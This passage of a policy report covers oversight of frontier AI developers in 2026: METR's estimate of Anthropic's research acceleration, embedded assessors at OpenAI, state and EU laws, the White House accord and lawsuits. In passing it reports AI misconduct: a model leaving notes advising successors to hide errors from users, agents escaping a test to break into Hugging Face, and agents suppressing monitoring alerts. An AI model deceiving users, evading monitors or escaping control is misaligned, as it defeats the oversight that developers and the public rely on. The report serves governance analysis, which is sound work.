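METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR saw internal models' test scores, figures for the computing used in training, and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up.

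Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate depends on its choice of method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress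 on messier work might be slower.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers misjudged their own speed, is a reason to distrust such figures. Even if they were accurate, the gap between 12 and 2 would show that little of each person's extra output turns into faster overall progress.

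Outsiders could not have produced this estimate from public models, because Anthropic had not released three of the models involved, which it finished training between July and October. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

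Anthropic alone decided what to redact. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that details of what drives the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason to hide methods but a weaker one to hide measurements, although a measurement can sometimes reveal the method.

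### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR also compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but allowed that the real figure might exceed two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

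NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader would not have guessed how close that estimate was to a doubling, or how unsure the company was. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold for automated research.

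METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold. METR published the review on November 5, and Anthropic announced five days later that it had met the threshold. McCandlish had already promised an update on where the company stood, so the review may have affected only the timing of the announcement.

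An earlier review had a more visible effect. In a February report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it, a question METR returned to in the autumn. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response, and METR published its review of the original alongside an updated one.

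Anthropic's policy requires outside reviews in some cases, such as after the company meets its threshold for automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for others, and it must approve the reviewers. Its approval is a useful check on executives who might prefer a lenient reviewer. But if the company draws up the list, approving reviewers gives the Trust less power than choosing them would. The Trust also doesn't hold the data, so a reviewer still depends on Anthropic for anything beyond the report.

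### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading developers, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | It may speak only with staff OpenAI has authorised |
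| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers one run, and a second assessment awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo Research is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether training rewards a model for subverting its controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. The last question has some urgency because OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes advising future versions to hide errors from users, as UA.News reports in *OpenAI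 to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that. The publication rule guards against presenting one person's misunderstanding as fact, but a worried employee is unlikely to speak freely if OpenAI will hear about it.

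Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that include on-site devices, access to raw reasoning and the right to ask for more, though OpenAI decides each request. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff given access and may screen them for conflicts of interest. Its own protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually delay moves between an assessor and the company it assessed.

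If Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also get the unredacted findings, while the public report will omit anything about internal models. Directors could therefore act on a finding about those models without customers knowing about it.

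Transluce does not consider its access "employee-level", and the other pilots do not reach that level either. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

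OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also linked the programme to the audits it promised in the White House accord. The projects still seem worth having. METR had already stress-tested the systems that monitor OpenAI's internal agents in a separate review. But the four projects are narrow, so a problem can fall outside all of them, where nobody has permission to examine it.

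### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests models for abilities that threaten national security. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. President Biden had ordered developers to report safety-test results to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Congress has not given CAISI the power to demand access to a model or block its release.

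Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, also depends on developers' cooperation. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given both institutes prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that rarely refused requests. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-using agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

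These institutes can draw on government knowledge of weapons that a private group may not lawfully hold. But the public may learn their results from the developer, as when Anthropic reported CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's repaired filters. The tests are officially voluntary, but developers may feel pressure to cooperate. The government used export controls in June to force Fable 5 off the market, and a developer that refused testing might reasonably fear something similar.

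### Staff who raise concerns

Employees can see problems that a visiting assessor would not know to ask about. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed some employees' warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. Employees can also help outsiders find the right evidence, but a serious dispute arose in October over how much they may share.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told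 the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Boise State Public Radio confirms that he was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an assessor can still send material the company has not cleared, especially if the rules are vague. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished openness.

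Whatever the answer, the firings give other staff an obvious reason to tell assessors less. The three researchers wrote that the firings had probably discouraged open disagreement about safety. All three criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that, in his last week, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and nobody could explain to him why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

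### Who pays, who opens the door and who edits

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Apollo said in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks its clients for a market fee. It refuses fees that depend on the result and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. Goodfire may have the closest commercial ties. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

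A fee does not necessarily corrupt an assessor, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. Donations don't guarantee independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. He objects that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

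Several of these gaps would be easy to close by requiring more disclosure. Avoiding every connection to the developers would be harder, because many people with the skills to examine a frontier model learned them at one of the companies. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's Risk Reports twice this year, which suggests that such ties don't always produce flattering results.

Access is harder to fix. Bak-Coleman argues that no standard of this kind can stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. That pressure would be hard to detect, because readers can't see the criticism an evaluator leaves out. Developers also have reasons to limit access, since each extra person who can reach the weights or training code could be a route for theft, and an assessor that works with several rivals could carry secrets between them. These risks justify secure computers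 and background checks, but they don't explain why an assessor should need permission to talk to a worried employee.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, including time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But the delay needs an end date, or the company can postpone bad news until it no longer matters. METR, Apollo and Transluce have all kept the right to say when redactions affect their conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing, but not whether it would have changed their minds.

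## What public rules require of the developers

The outside assessors described above work on terms the developers agree to. Public rules could change that, but no federal law yet sets safety standards for frontier models. The binding rules come from a few states and the European Union. Most require a developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so the company still decides what is safe enough.

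| | Which developers | Time to report an incident | Enforcer and maximum penalty | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ training operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days | Attorney general, $1 million per violation | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, acceptable risk, release |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases | Attorney general, $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same, though a state office will review the framework |
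| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Generally over 10²⁵ training operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Risk tiers, acceptable risk, release, but not which main risks to assess |

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Goodwin, 2025). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would take almost four months to do that many. A bank or insurer that only uses Claude has no duties under the Act.

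A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of its risk assessments and any part that outside evaluators played. Smaller covered developers have to publish only the basic facts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

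Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the changes, which include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excusing false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final Act, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report, only if it leads to death or injury.

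New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that a March 2026 amendment brought the Act's definitions close to California's but kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will administer the Act and can write rules under it. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, DIGIT will review the companies' frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will also evaluate AI systems.

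Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says current guidance makes these quarterly. This may be the Act's most useful provision, because the worst incidents of 2026 began inside the companies, before any release. The state should learn of dangers from models the public does not know exist, but it will see the developer's summary rather than the evidence.

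The fines are small for companies of this size. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer will probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and how customers react to it.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary of the new rules by the lawyer Tam. None of the four assessment projects at OpenAI tests whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, so these audits would probably fill that gap.

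### The European code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, so Meta, which refused, has to show by other means that it complies.

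Signatories write a safety and security framework with their own risk tiers and their own test for acceptable risk, much as developers do in California. But the code specifies more of what the framework must contain. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code also generally calls for independent evaluators to test the model.

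Davis Wright Tremaine points out that developers send the full documents to the EU's AI Office, while California requires them to publish theirs. Publication lets researchers find mistakes. A confidential filing can include details that would help an attacker, but the public then depends on the regulator to review it well.

As adopted, the Act allows the Commission to fine these developers from August 2, 2026. A fine of 3% of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, enough to affect a launch decision.

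### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026 to meet both sets of rules. It serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that the European code requires. OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and describes the newer document as applying parts of that framework to particular legal duties.

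The laws changed which harms OpenAI has to write about. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm. That threshold is close to the statutory definition, although the statutes also count serious injuries.

The code also required OpenAI to cover harmful manipulation, a year after the company stopped tracking persuasion, but let it decide how much to say. The resulting section has little detail. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

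The description of Tier 3 for cyberattack closely follows the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so a model like Astra belongs in Tier 3. OpenAI then weighs the scale and probability of harm against the safeguards in place. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", it does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. Otherwise, it may deploy the model, and it records its reasons and the conditions under which they might no longer hold.

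The document gives no number for the acceptable level. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. The document also omits the Preparedness Framework's explicit promise to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it published under the Act, so one of OpenAI's strictest promises seems to lie outside the text that California can most easily enforce.

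OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model evades oversight. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which is neither a release nor ordinary internal use. OpenAI says its risk assessments may take place during development, which does not commit it to carrying one out before a dangerous test.

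Every six months, OpenAI will decide whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. At the pace of releases in 2026, that exception could apply often.

OpenAI can also rewrite the whole document. Its legal staff run the process, and material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the document does not say that either must approve them. OpenAI must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so it could weaken a safeguard and explain why weeks later without breaking a promise. The main restraint is publicity, which works only if someone compares the old and new versions.

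### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

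1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

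Banks divide up risk control in much the same way. With this division, nobody is the only judge of their own work. For example, when an OpenAI agent escaped to the internet in September, the automatic switch that should have ended the run failed. A separate team responsible for testing such switches might have found the fault beforehand.

The newsletter AI Central counts 308 words in the accord and finds no enforcement mechanism, named auditors, deadlines or consequences for a company that ignores it. It argues that the signatories already had all four layers. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

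The White House's SI Force, which Trump set up to coordinate work on AI, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The accord provides no penalty for missing the deadline.

But the White House can pressure developers in other ways. After the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market in June, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) says that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. It cites two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A developer may well treat a voluntary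 deadline as compulsory, and the public will not see what the two sides agreed to.

### Enforcement under older laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, does not need an AI-specific law to investigate a developer. On September 30 it confirmed that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It has not announced any finding that a company broke the law.

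The FTC also plans to send demands to outside organisations, and AI Central names METR as one of them. A demand to METR could bring out evidence that developers kept out of its public reports. It could also make developers more cautious about what they show assessors.

California went further on November 16, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that it created a public nuisance, a danger to the public at large, by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says Bonta accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight.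 Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* adds that the state wants mandatory monitoring, secure test environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalties would total $200,000, so the orders would matter far more than the penalties.

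OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. That supports suing more companies or adopting a general rule, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own controls. That claim is probably the state's strongest, because a court can compare OpenAI's promises with its records. Public nuisance law developed around hazards such as pollution and blocked roads, and applying it to a software test is newer.

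Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures, such as its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. This may lead developers to disclose less where the law lets them, which is a reason to make incident reports compulsory.

News accounts of the complaint mention nuisance and unfair competition but not SB 53, possibly because of how the Act defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model qualifies only if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without an injury, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

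The state also had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. But the suit is likely to be popular, since 64% of American adults said in an AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast.

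### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much control they would take from developers.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
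|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless the government steps in | The government, which must approve each advanced model first | The developer, if the model meets government standards and the Commerce Secretary does not block it |
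| Who sets the pace of research | The developer | The developer | The government could set limits |

The FRONTIER Act would leave the most to companies, since it has no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required a new Commerce under secretary to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Such requirements would help with the vague wording in the companies' own documents. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the July version would also have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

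Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. At present a developer can release a model unless somebody stops it. Under the bill, the timing of releases would depend largely on how quickly the regulator worked.

The SAFE AI Act would regulate developers' internal work most closely. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which might have revealed the problems at OpenAI earlier. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so Hugging Face could presumably have claimed its losses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues point out that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

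They also criticise the draft's timetable. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 alone.

None of the proposals is likely to become law soon without the president's support. Trump dismissed calls for regulation in September and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate for the Congress that begins in January. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted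 for a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

California may act first. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended that the state be able to order a model's shutdown in an emergency, keep independent evaluators at every major developer, and limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on these recommendations. The legislature returns on December 7.

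### Should developers write their own rules?

Developers have much of the expertise, and the rules they write can keep up with the technology. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a law that used that test as its standard would already be useless for the strongest models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

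*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, accepts this but adds a condition. Lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may be too late if they wait for proof, so the report supports letting companies design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence while public bodies check the claims. It also finds California still needs stronger evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents and a way to deal with AI that automates AI research. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and regulators will struggle to find experts without such ties.

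Developers have a conflict of interest, because the people who decide whether a risk is acceptable also gain from the launch. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline of tougher legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, it included government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but the text it gives lawmakers is better evidence of what it wants than Amodei's outline.

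Competition makes the conflict worse. If the law enforces only what each company has promised, a developer that makes specific promises takes on more legal risk than a rival that makes vague ones, which rewards vagueness over time. Minimum requirements would reduce this advantage by limiting how little a company could promise.

Better auditing alone would not solve this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). She and her co-authors also warn in a paper that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. None of the state frontier laws would cover a model that wrongly recommends stopping thousands of people's benefits.

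Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed as a middle course an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. It could hire experts and update its rules quickly. But FINRA answers to a federal agency that can reject its rules, and an AI version without that oversight would leave the companies judging one another. Ramzanali and Lenhart instead want Congress to create an expert agency with powers over competition and data as well as safety.

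Critics also suspect that large developers welcome strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. AI Central makes this argument about the accord, whose four layers match what the signatories already have. It also reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sees the labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors. Supporters reply that the rules apply only to the biggest spenders. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said the July FRONTIER Act tied its coverage to substantial spending on AI research so that smaller companies could avoid unnecessary red tape.

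The reply is convincing for start-ups, since a company that builds on someone else's model has almost nothing to do under these laws. It is less convincing for a developer just over the threshold. If audits and testing cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 2% of it on them, while Anthropic would spend about 0.015% at its latest annualized revenue. Computing is also getting cheaper, so more companies will cross a fixed computing threshold each year. California's Department of Technology must recommend annually whether to update the definitions, which should help if legislators act on its advice.

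Rules could also put a developer at a disadvantage for publishing its model's weights. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require developers of advanced systems to be able to suspend them or shut them down. OpenAI and Anthropic can do that because their models' weights stay on machines they control. A company that publishes its weights cannot recall the copies, so such a rule would favour closed models even if the publisher were as rich as Meta.
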